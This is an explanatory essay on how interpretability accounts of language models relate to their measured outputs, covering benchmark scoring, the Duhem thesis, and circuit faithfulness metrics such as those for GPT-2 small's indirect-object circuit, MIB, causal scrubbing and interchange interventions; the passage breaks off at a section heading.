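# How theoretical accounts of a neural network should relate to its measured behaviour

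## Accounts, measured outputs and what counts as a conflict

A neural network is a computer program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. People don't set the weights by hand. A training procedure adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs are roughly what the trainers want. Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and assign a probability to every word that might come next. No designer chose how a trained model does its work, so researchers have to find out. They propose *accounts*, meaning theories or explanations of why the network behaves as it does. They also record *measured outputs*: the probabilities the model gives, the text it writes, or its score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions.

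A theoretical account of a neural network can disagree with the network's measured behaviour. For example, an account may imply that a model can add when the model gets sums wrong, or a theorem may imply that networks of some design cannot do a task that one such network does well. Whether the disagreement is a real conflict depends on exactly what the account covers and on every step between the network and the recorded number.

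### From weights to a score

Take a benchmark of addition problems. Training has already fixed the weights. A tester writes each problem into a prompt and runs the model through a *harness*, the prompts, tools, limits and software of the evaluation. The text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities:

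$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the tester sets. Software draws one token at random with these probabilities (or takes the most probable token if the temperature is zero), adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A scoring rule compares the finished text with an answer key and gives a mark of 1 or 0, and the score is the average of these marks.

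Something can go wrong at each of these stages. The weights may already hold the answers because the test questions leaked into the training data. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite evidence that this happened with OpenAI's GPT-4, which did much worse than reported on problems from the programming contest Codeforces that were not in its training data. The harness may cut an answer off at a length limit. The probabilities can mislead a tester who reads them directly, since a model about to write "The answer is 825" gives "825" a low probability as the next token. Sampling can also pick a wrong token. If the choice is between two tokens and the right one leads by 2 logits, sampling at temperature 1 picks the wrong one about 12% of the time, while at temperature zero it never does. A strict scoring rule may reject "1,024" because the key has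 "1024". Finally, an average score doesn't show how the errors are distributed, so 92% can mean occasional slips everywhere or total failure on one kind of sum.

Millière and Buckner discuss the inference from a test score to an ability in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it purports to measure. Their example is theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe. Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on classic false-belief stories. Ullman then made minor changes to the stories that did not alter the required inference, and performance dropped sharply. Familiarity with the published stories would be an *auxiliary factor*, something that causes success or failure on a test but is not part of the ability the test targets.

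Some of these stages are much easier to inspect than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a network is a deterministic function whose weights researchers know, so they can compute its output on any input, repeat the observation perfectly and intervene at any point. This applies only up to the stage where the network produces probabilities, and only to people who have the weights. The sampler then introduces chance, and the scoring rule introduces convention. A tester who uses a model through a company's interface may see only the final text.

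### Three kinds of account

Many accounts describe a mechanism in the weights. As a network processes an input, it produces intermediate numbers at each point of the computation, its *activations*. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, on the researchers' account, produces a given behaviour. To check whether a part matters, researchers perform an *ablation*: they replace the part's activations with uninformative ones (zeros, an average, or values from another input) and watch what changes. What they watch is often the *logit difference*, the logit of the right next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. At temperature 1 it has a simple meaning:

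$$z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A logit difference of zero means that the network gives the two tokens equal probability, and a difference of 2 means that the correct token is about seven times as probable as the other. Ablation follows the reasoning of controlled experiments, in which something is a cause if changing it would change the effect. Researchers also do the reverse, ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which is one measure of the circuit's *faithfulness*.

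An account of this kind covers the computation from prompt to logits, but not the sampler or the scoring rule. It may not even determine the model's answer, because a circuit that explains why "Paris" gets a higher logit than "Rome" leaves open whether a third token gets a higher logit than both. Not every true description of the computation is a mechanism, either. An entire language model could be written as a single enormous mathematical function, but Millière and Buckner argue that this would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a specific context.

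A mathematical theory concerns a whole class of networks rather than any particular prompt or test. It may show what networks of a certain design can compute, whatever their weights, or what training tends to produce under simplifying assumptions, such as layers of infinite width. Such results often hold for inputs of unlimited length, or only in a limit that no real network reaches. A theorem that a design must fail on long enough inputs can therefore be consistent with an excellent score on short ones.

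Other claims are about what a model knows or can do, such as "this model knows how to add". Such a claim concerns what the model would do over a wide range of prompts and harnesses, not any single stage between the weights and a benchmark score. The score is evidence for the claim only if every one of those stages worked correctly. It is easy to find measurements that conflict with claims of this kind, but hard to tell what the conflict means.

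An account and a measured output conflict when the account, together with assumptions about the intervening stages, implies a different output from the one recorded. Philosophers of science studied both recorded results and added assumptions of this kind long before language models existed.

### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, argued that scientific theories typically explain *phenomena* rather than observations. Phenomena are the facts for which *data*, the records that experiments produce, serve as evidence. In particle physics, bubble-chamber photographs are data that provide evidence for weak neutral currents, a phenomenon. In psychology, the data include reaction times and error rates, and one phenomenon they provide evidence for is the recency effect, people's better recall of the last items on a list.

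Their main example is the melting point of lead, which experimenters estimate from repeated thermometer readings. The readings scatter because each one also depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and how quickly the observer notices the melt. If these small causes act independently, are about equal in size and push readings up as often as down, the mean is a good estimate of the true value, and the experimenter reports something like 327.5 ± 0.1 °C. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 °C, but it could not explain why a particular reading was slightly high and should not be expected to.

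For language models, the transcripts and marks are data. Phenomena would be facts such as "this model adds three-digit numbers reliably" or "this model fails when a carry has to pass through a nine". An account of the model's arithmetic has to fit facts like these, but it does not have to explain why the sampler drew a bad token on one question.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because measurement errors in a benchmark need not cancel and a network's mistakes often repeat. A faulty answer key can only lower a perfect adder's score, so asking more questions reduces the scatter but not the bias. A score of 92% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.9 points, but that figure covers only the chance variation in which questions were asked. With the temperature at zero, the same prompt gives the same wrong answer every time, apart from small effects of rounding in the hardware. An experimenter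 whose thermometer read high by the same amount on every trial with one sample would look for the cause rather than call it scatter. A repeatable error may therefore be a phenomenon in its own right, and the defender of an account cannot dismiss it as noise merely because it is rare.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose that the phenomenon is secure and the account still implies something else. Logic does not yet convict the account. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing at the start of the twentieth century, observed that a physical hypothesis seldom implies any observation by itself. It needs help from further assumptions: about the instruments, about the surroundings, about which other causes are at work. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic, which in compressed form, with $T$ for the theory, $A$ for the auxiliary assumptions and $O$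 for the predicted observation, runs:

$$(T \wedge A) \rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg (T \wedge A)$$

At least one member of the bundle is false, but in Duhem's words "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the standard illustration, which comes from astronomy. Uranus did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led observers to Neptune in 1846. Mercury also departed from its calculated orbit, by less than an eightieth of a degree per century, and Leverrier again proposed an unknown planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody found it. This time the theory was at fault,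 and the anomaly disappeared when Einstein's general relativity replaced it. Astronomers could not have determined from the discrepancies alone whether the theory or the assumed number of planets was wrong.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief despite contrary experience by changing enough other beliefs. Duhem's narrower version is enough for research on neural networks, because a benchmark score tests an account only together with assumptions about the prompt, the sampler, the answer key and the choice of questions.

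Gillies also limits the thesis, since some hypotheses can be tested more or less on their own. For example, enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. By the same reasoning, there is very little risk of wrongly blaming an auxiliary assumption when an account implies "825 has the highest logit after this prompt", because anyone with the weights can check. The risk is great when an account implies "the model will score 100%". For cases where logic leaves the choice open, Duhem appealed to the scientist's "good sense". That offers little as a method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry remarks of the planetary cases. But researchers with access to a network are better placed than Leverrier was, because they can change the temperature or the scoring rule, leave everything else alone and run the test again.

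### How much an explanation may leave out

Even with the fault located, people can disagree about whether it counts against the account, because they expect different things of an explanation.

Mechanists hold that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the parts that produce it and how they work together. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, apply this to models of the brain, requiring that the elements of an explanatory model map plausibly onto the elements of the mechanism. In the full statement, which Cao and Yamins (2021) quote in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, the model's variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities and features of organization, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. The requirement is meant to distinguish explanation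 from accurate description, since a formula might predict every output of a system without showing how the system works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that the intermediate steps of an explanation of a neural network should closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, and that agreement in the final output is not enough.

Craver applied the standard strictly. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse included channels that open and close in the cell's membrane but did not specify the molecules responsible, so Craver called it a "mechanism sketch". Critics took him to mean that more detail always makes a better explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies this and grants that scientists often leave details out for good practical reasons.

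Defenders of idealization go further and hold that leaving causes out is part of what makes an explanation good. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose theory is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, starts from the complete physical story behind an event and removes or weakens whatever the event did not depend on. If a rock breaks a window, the complete story includes the path of every splinter, but explaining why the window broke requires almost none of that detail. Idealized models also distort some causes, and Strevens defends this in the same way. In a passage quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, he calls the distorted factors "details that do not matter to the explanatory target". Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, challenges the mapping requirement directly.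 She argues that the mechanists' framework cannot accommodate a mathematical model that neuroscientists use to give explanations.

In practice, the two camps are closer than this suggests. According to *The idealization of causation in mechanistic explanation*, biologists routinely and deliberately misrepresent causal relations in their mechanistic explanations. Cao and Yamins want to keep the mapping requirement, but they let a model omit detail as long as it stays "runnable", meaning that it keeps enough of the causal structure to reproduce the phenomenon. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which phenomenon to explain. For example, Strevens's method allows the splinters to be left out only when explaining *whether* the window broke, so an explanation of why it broke into those particular pieces must include them.

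### A circuit that adds and a model that scores 92%

In an invented example, researchers study a small language model and report a circuit that adds three-digit numbers correctly. It adds each column of digits, carries to the left whenever a column reaches ten, and raises the logit of the right answer. A tester draws 1,000 pairs of three-digit numbers at random and asks the model for the sums. The model gets 920 right, although the account seemed to imply that it would get all 1,000.

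*The account is wrong.* Suppose the circuit works out each carry from the two digits in the neighbouring column and ignores any carry into that column. This makes no difference for most sums, but it does for 457 + 348. The units make 15 and send a carry to the tens. The tens digits make 9 and reach 10 only with that carry, so the circuit sends nothing to the hundreds and produces 705 instead of 805. In 4.5% of random pairs, the tens digits total nine and the units produce a carry. In 4.9%, the hundreds digits total nine and the tens produce a carry. Both happen in 0.4%, so the circuit should fail on about 8.9% of pairs and score about 91%, which is about one standard error from the recorded 92%. If nearly all of the 80 errors fall on sums of this sort, and the circuit's own activations go wrong on them, then the circuit does not add correctly. Its discoverers probably checked it on sums with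 easier carries.

*The account is incomplete.* Now suppose that the circuit carries correctly. When the researchers ablate the rest of the network and run the circuit on the 80 missed sums, it gets all 80 right. Another part of the network raises the logits of numbers that have already appeared in the prompt, and on those 80 sums it outweighs the circuit. When the researchers ablate only that part, the model scores 100%. The original account was true of the circuit but left a *remainder*, the part of the measured behaviour that an explanation does not reproduce. Whether the omission is a defect depends on the question. If the question is "how does this model add?", the copying part can be left out, like the splinter in the window example. But it is one of the causes that made the difference to the model's answers, so both a mechanist and Strevens would require the researchers to include it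 when the question is "why does this model give the answers it gives?"

*The test is misleading.* Suppose, finally, that the right answer has the highest logit on all 1,000 sums. For simplicity, let each answer be a single token with one serious rival, and let the right answer always lead by 2.44 logits. At temperature 1, the sampler will pick the right answer 92% of the time, because $\ln(0.92/0.08) \approx 2.44$. At temperature zero, the same network scores 100%. A scoring rule that requires an exact match could also lower the score by about eight points. About 60% of random three-digit pairs add up to 1,000 or more, and the rule would mark a correct answer wrong if the model put a comma in it, which might happen in roughly one in eight of those cases.

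More than one of the verdicts can be true at once, since the 80 errors could include some broken carries, some copied numbers and some commas. Whether a figure misleads also depends on its use. Someone who runs the model at temperature 1 will get a wrong sum about one time in twelve, so 92% is the correct figure for that person. It is misleading only as evidence about which answer the network ranks first, which is what the circuit was supposed to explain.

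## Scoring how much of a behaviour an explanation reproduces

In the addition example, the circuit either produced the right sum or it didn't. When researchers ablate everything outside a real circuit, the behaviour usually survives in a weakened form, so they need to measure how much is left. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports the most studied case, a circuit in GPT-2 small. This language model from 2019 has 117 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, but researchers still try out new scoring methods on it.

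In the indirect object identification task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and recorded the logit difference between the two names. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts.

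That figure measures the model's preference between the two names, not its accuracy. The right name got an average probability of only 49%, so other words took a large share. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is 79.7%. The two sets of prompts may differ, but some of the gap between the figures probably comes from prompts on which a third word, such as "the", beats both names. The circuit is meant to explain the preference between the names, and every score below is based on that preference.

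### What the 26 heads do

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*. At each token position, a head gives a weight to that token and to each earlier one. It collects information from ("attends to") the tokens with large weights and adds the result to the activations at the current position. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Each layer also contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

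Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. They assign this work to 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
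| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal at the second "John", using what the previous-token heads recorded at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
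| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Contribute little normally, but raise the logit of "Mary" if someone ablates the name movers |

They found the groups by working backwards from the logits. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced what one head sent to one later part of the network with what it would have sent on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that route mattered. They then checked what the heads on that route did. For example, if a name mover attends fully to a name, its output puts that name among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

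Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other "backup" heads took over the copying. They guess that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, causes this. Whatever the cause, it makes ablation harder to interpret, since an ablated network can rely on parts that were nearly inactive in the intact one.

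### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablate the heads outside it, replacing each one's activations with their average over prompts that mention three different names. These averages preserve the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but they erase which name occurred twice. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference that remains when only the circuit $C$ works normally, and $F(M)$ that of the whole model. Faithfulness requires the gap between them to be small:

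$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

The circuit's 26 heads recover 87% of the model's score of 3.56, but every MLP was also left working normally. The 87% depends on the MLPs as well as the heads, because the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

Faithfulness is a weak test on its own. Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller, naive circuit, which leaves out the backup heads, the two negative name movers and a few others. Its gap was only 0.1, so by this measure it is a better explanation than the larger circuit, even though the negative name movers strongly affect the intact model's output. Those heads lower the logit difference, so leaving them out can offset the effect of other omissions.

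Completeness is meant to catch omissions. Suppose that a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and that either is enough for the task. An account that lists only one copy is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on with the other copy. So the requirement is that for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the following *incompleteness score* should be small:

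$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without $K$. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the gaps were small. They then ran an adversarial search, building subsets one part at a time and always choosing the part that widened the gap most. It found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the definition, which covers *every* subset. The naive circuit fails even on random subsets, but the two do about equally badly under the adversarial search.

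*Minimality* guards against padding. For every part $v$ of the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other parts for which removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ accounts for redundancy. In the model with two copies, removing part of one copy has no effect unless the other copy is also gone. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the model's logit difference, or about 0.04 logits. A change of that size shifts the odds between the names by less than 4%. Hypothesis testing offers a less arbitrary threshold, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied such statistical tests to published circuits. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

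All these numbers also depend on the prompts. Wang and colleagues used their account to design prompts that should confuse the model, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. Both names then occur twice, so repetition no longer distinguishes John from Mary. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This supports the account, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover. We can't infer from a score of 87% on the 15 templates how well the circuit would do on these prompts.

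### The floor and the average

Dividing $F(C)$ by $F(M)$ gives full credit for anything the network does even with the whole circuit ablated. Later studies often subtract that floor. With $m$ for the chosen measure, here the average logit difference, and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated, the normalised score is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

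Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5, the circuit's is 3.1, and ablating everything leaves 0.5. The score is (3.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.87, close to the plain ratio of 3.1 / 3.5, or 0.89. If ablating everything left 2.5 instead, the circuit would add only 0.6 of a possible 1.0, so its score would be 0.60, while the plain ratio would still be 0.89.

In both versions, errors on different prompts can cancel out. For example, if the model gives a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts and a circuit gives 5 and 1, both average 3, so the circuit scores 100% although it is off by 2 logits on each prompt. A circuit that gave 7 and −1 would also score 100%, even though it would give the wrong name the higher logit on the second prompt. Taking the absolute difference between circuit and model on each prompt before averaging avoids this. For the circuit that gives 5 and 1, the average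 difference is 2 logits, two thirds of the model's own logit difference.

This happens with the real circuit too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored it on each prompt separately and found that the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

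The score also depends on whether you average or divide first. Suppose the model gives 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit gives 3 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gives the real circuit a substantially higher score.

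### One circuit, many scores

The method of ablation makes an even bigger difference. Miller and colleagues list six choices in it, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

One choice is between *nodes* and *edges*. Ablating a node, such as a head, changes what every later part of the network receives from it. Ablating an edge changes only what one particular later part receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Another choice is between mean ablation, as they used it, and *resample ablation*, which takes the replacement activations from a single other prompt. Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the same circuit in the same model:

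| Change to the original method | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| None (nodes, averages, only the positions the circuit specifies) | 87%, as first reported |
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Higher; the median is well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Ignore the distinction between token positions | Lower |
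| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the subject first ("John and Mary") | Higher |

Some combinations scored below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

Miller and colleagues help settle some of this by recommending that if an account consists of edges at particular positions, the test should ablate edges at those positions. For this circuit, that test gives a median well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers "Mary" more strongly than the model does, so something outside the circuit must be holding the preference down, and the account leaves it out.

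The choice of replacement values is harder, because there may be no neutral option. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network whose workings are known exactly, because it was compiled from a written program instead of trained. It outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero (zero ablation) destroys the information and breaks the network, while filling it with values from another input (resampling) changes nothing. The edge therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when grading three automatic search methods based on resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three scored perfectly when they were set up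 to work on edges and graded against the resampling circuit.

The indirect-object task has the same ambiguity. Zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, so to pass, a circuit must include the components that supply it. Replacing activations with their averages over prompts with three names preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. A circuit can explain one of these tasks without explaining the other.

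Replacement values can also push a model towards a wrong answer. In a test where a model had to recall which of three sports an athlete plays, replacing activations with an average that removed all the information left accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resampling activations from an athlete in a different sport left it at 0%, because they pointed to the wrong sport. Normalising by the floor corrects for part of this, but two researchers who report "faithfulness" without these details may be reporting different quantities.

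### What MIB standardised

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) responded with *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods that fixes these choices for everyone. It has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Its main models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner that supplies the replacement activations. MIB computes the normalised score for every circuit on a private test set with names and objects that are not in the public data.

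Mueller and colleagues also noticed that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the parts that help the model do the task, and others wanted every part that affects its behaviour, helpful or not. MIB has a measure for each. Let $f(C_k)$ be the score of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the model's edges. Then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

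The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be as high as possible, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) should be zero. A method whose circuits score 1.2 at half of the sizes and 0.8 at the other half has a CPR of 1.0 and a CMD of 0.2. CMD is the relevant measure for explaining what the model does, because a circuit can raise its CPR by leaving out parts like the negative name movers. CMD prevents an overshoot at one circuit size from cancelling a shortfall at another, but it still has the problem of averages, because each $f(C_k)$ is a single number for the whole set of prompts.

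The choice of ablation also affected scores here. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of every edge from gradients instead of ablating each one, scored 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with average activations. Mueller and colleagues had expected this difference because MIB tests all circuits with counterfactual activations. Using one ablation for every circuit makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't show that the chosen ablation is the right one.

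A better check is to see whether a method finds a circuit that is already known. Mueller and colleagues trained an extra model to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they had designed. They scored methods by how reliably they ranked the true edges above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing. Ablating the edges one at a time scored only 0.28, worse than the random ranking at 0.44, although the same method had an almost perfect CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small. The low score may be partly because the method is slow and they ran it on fewer examples, and the two networks also differ. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a good CMD as proof that a method has found the real mechanism.

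Later methods have improved the scores, mostly by small amounts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team discarded edges whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful from one sample of prompts to another. This worked well on indirect objects, with CMDs between 0.01 and 0.04, but on Llama's multiple-choice questions the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a simpler method. Another team combined several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small, up from 2.30. A CPR that high means the circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does.

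Scoring is still under discussion after MIB. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems and propose their own framework with five dimensions.

### Causal scrubbing

The scores so far measure *which* parts matter. The table also describes what each of the seven groups does, but the faithfulness score would still be 87% if every description were wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a method for testing such descriptions. It relies on the idea that a description implies certain activations are interchangeable. If a head only detects whether a name is a repeat, its activation from one prompt with a repeated name should work equally well in any other such prompt.

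One of Redwood Research's examples is a small network that takes in three numbers. According to the hypothesis, activation A records whether the first number is greater than 3, B records whether the second is, and D records whether at least one of the two is. The third number and another activation, C, don't matter. The test goes backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). D should be "true".
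2. Pick another input for which D should also be "true", say (8, 0, 4). Here A should be "true" and B "false".
3. For A, pick a new input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, pick one whose second number isn't, such as (2, 3, 8). Compute A and B from these, with random values for everything that shouldn't affect them.
4. Compute D from the new A and B, take C from a random input and run the rest of the network.
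5. Repeat this for many reference inputs and compare the network's average performance with its normal performance.

After all the swaps, almost no activations come from the original input. If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change. But if A also encoded how large the first number is, and the network used that information, the swaps would scramble it and performance would drop.

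Wang and colleagues did one swap of this kind, though without the full procedure. If the S-inhibition heads pass on only the *position* of the first "John", their activations from a prompt with other names in the same positions should work just as well. Swapping in those activations reduced the average logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. So position is a large part of what these heads transmit, but they also transmit which name to avoid.

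Redwood Research prefers resampling over using zeros or averages because a claim like "C doesn't matter" means that C holds no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work with C deleted. An average can also be a value that the network never produces. If a head always outputs either 1 or −1, its average may be 0, and later parts of the network may respond to 0 in ways unrelated to the hypothesis.

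Redwood Research acknowledges that passing the test does not prove a hypothesis. The test checks whether the inputs that a hypothesis groups together are interchangeable, so a different description that grouped them the same way would pass too. Vague hypotheses also pass easily. If someone claims that every detail of every activation matters, no swaps are allowed and performance is unchanged. Redwood Research therefore suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching how much performance drops. The full procedure is also hard to scale because it follows every path through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Redwood Research applied the test to a small network that checks whether parentheses balance and to a two-layer language model.

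### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the answer alone. An *interchange intervention* makes a swap that should *change* the answer, and checks that it changes to the right thing. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $s = x + y$, stores it at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. To test this:

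1. Choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).
2. Run the *algorithm* on the base input, but set $s$ to its value for the source input, 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the *network* on the source input and save the activations at $L$.
4. Run the network on the base input with the saved activations at $L$, and check whether it also outputs 12.

With $H$ for the algorithm, $N$ for the network, $a$ for the base input and $a'$ for the source input, the requirement is

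$$H^{s \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) \quad \text{for all } a, a'$$

If this holds for every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way. In practice, researchers try many pairs and report the proportion that match, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The words "for all" are important because a wrong hypothesis can pass on some input pairs. Suppose that $L$ in the example really stores $y + z$. The swap would then give 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12, so the wrong hypothesis would pass. A source input of (4, 5, 9) would reveal the error, since the hypothesis still predicts 12 but the network would output 15. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of input pairs can miss the cases that matter.

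Geiger and colleagues used the method on two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One, built on the language model BERT, got 88% of a hard test set right, and the other, an older design called an LSTM, got 46%. The test's creators had generated the correct answers with a logical algorithm. Under interchange interventions, the BERT network partly matched simplified versions of that algorithm, and the LSTM did not match them at all.

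Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the indirect-object circuit. They gave the S-inhibition heads the activations from prompts in which the two names had exchanged roles. If these heads determine which name the name movers avoid, the model should now predict John. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, an almost complete reversal. This is stronger evidence for the role of these heads than the 87%, because deleting a part can cause damage for many reasons, while few mechanisms would produce this reversal.

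*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) later turned the test into a training objective, so that a network learns to match a chosen algorithm. A variable may also be spread over many neurons, so researchers use distributed interchange interventions to look for it along learned directions in the activations. In *Causal Abstraction* (2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues generalised the underlying theory and presented it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms.

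MIB also scores interchange interventions. One of its hypotheses is that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, like the circuit in the addition example. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the swap removes the carry, so the output should change from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues' best match was 65% in Llama 3.1 and 44% in the smaller Gemma 2. For school science questions, where the variable was the chosen answer, the best match was close to 100%. Either carrying is only part of how these models add, or the researchers searched in the wrong places. In the 2025 competition, one team raised the scores in this part of MIB by using more flexible, non-linear methods to locate variables, but such methods also make it easier to find a match that means little.

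Before computing any of these percentages, Mueller and colleagues removed every example the model had answered incorrectly. Their method therefore tests only explanations of how a model reaches correct answers. For the model that got 920 of 1,000 sums right, it would leave out all 80 errors, so a perfect score would be compatible with any explanation of them.

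## What to make of the part an explanation leaves out

The indirect-object circuit reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. The network computes its logits deterministically, so the remaining 13% can't be strictly random. When researchers call such a remainder noise, they mean many small effects that have little to do with the behaviour and follow no pattern worth describing. The remainder could instead come from a mechanism that nobody has found yet, like the copying part that spoiled 80 sums in the addition example. A faithfulness score measures only the size of the remainder, so it can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

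### Features and reconstruction error

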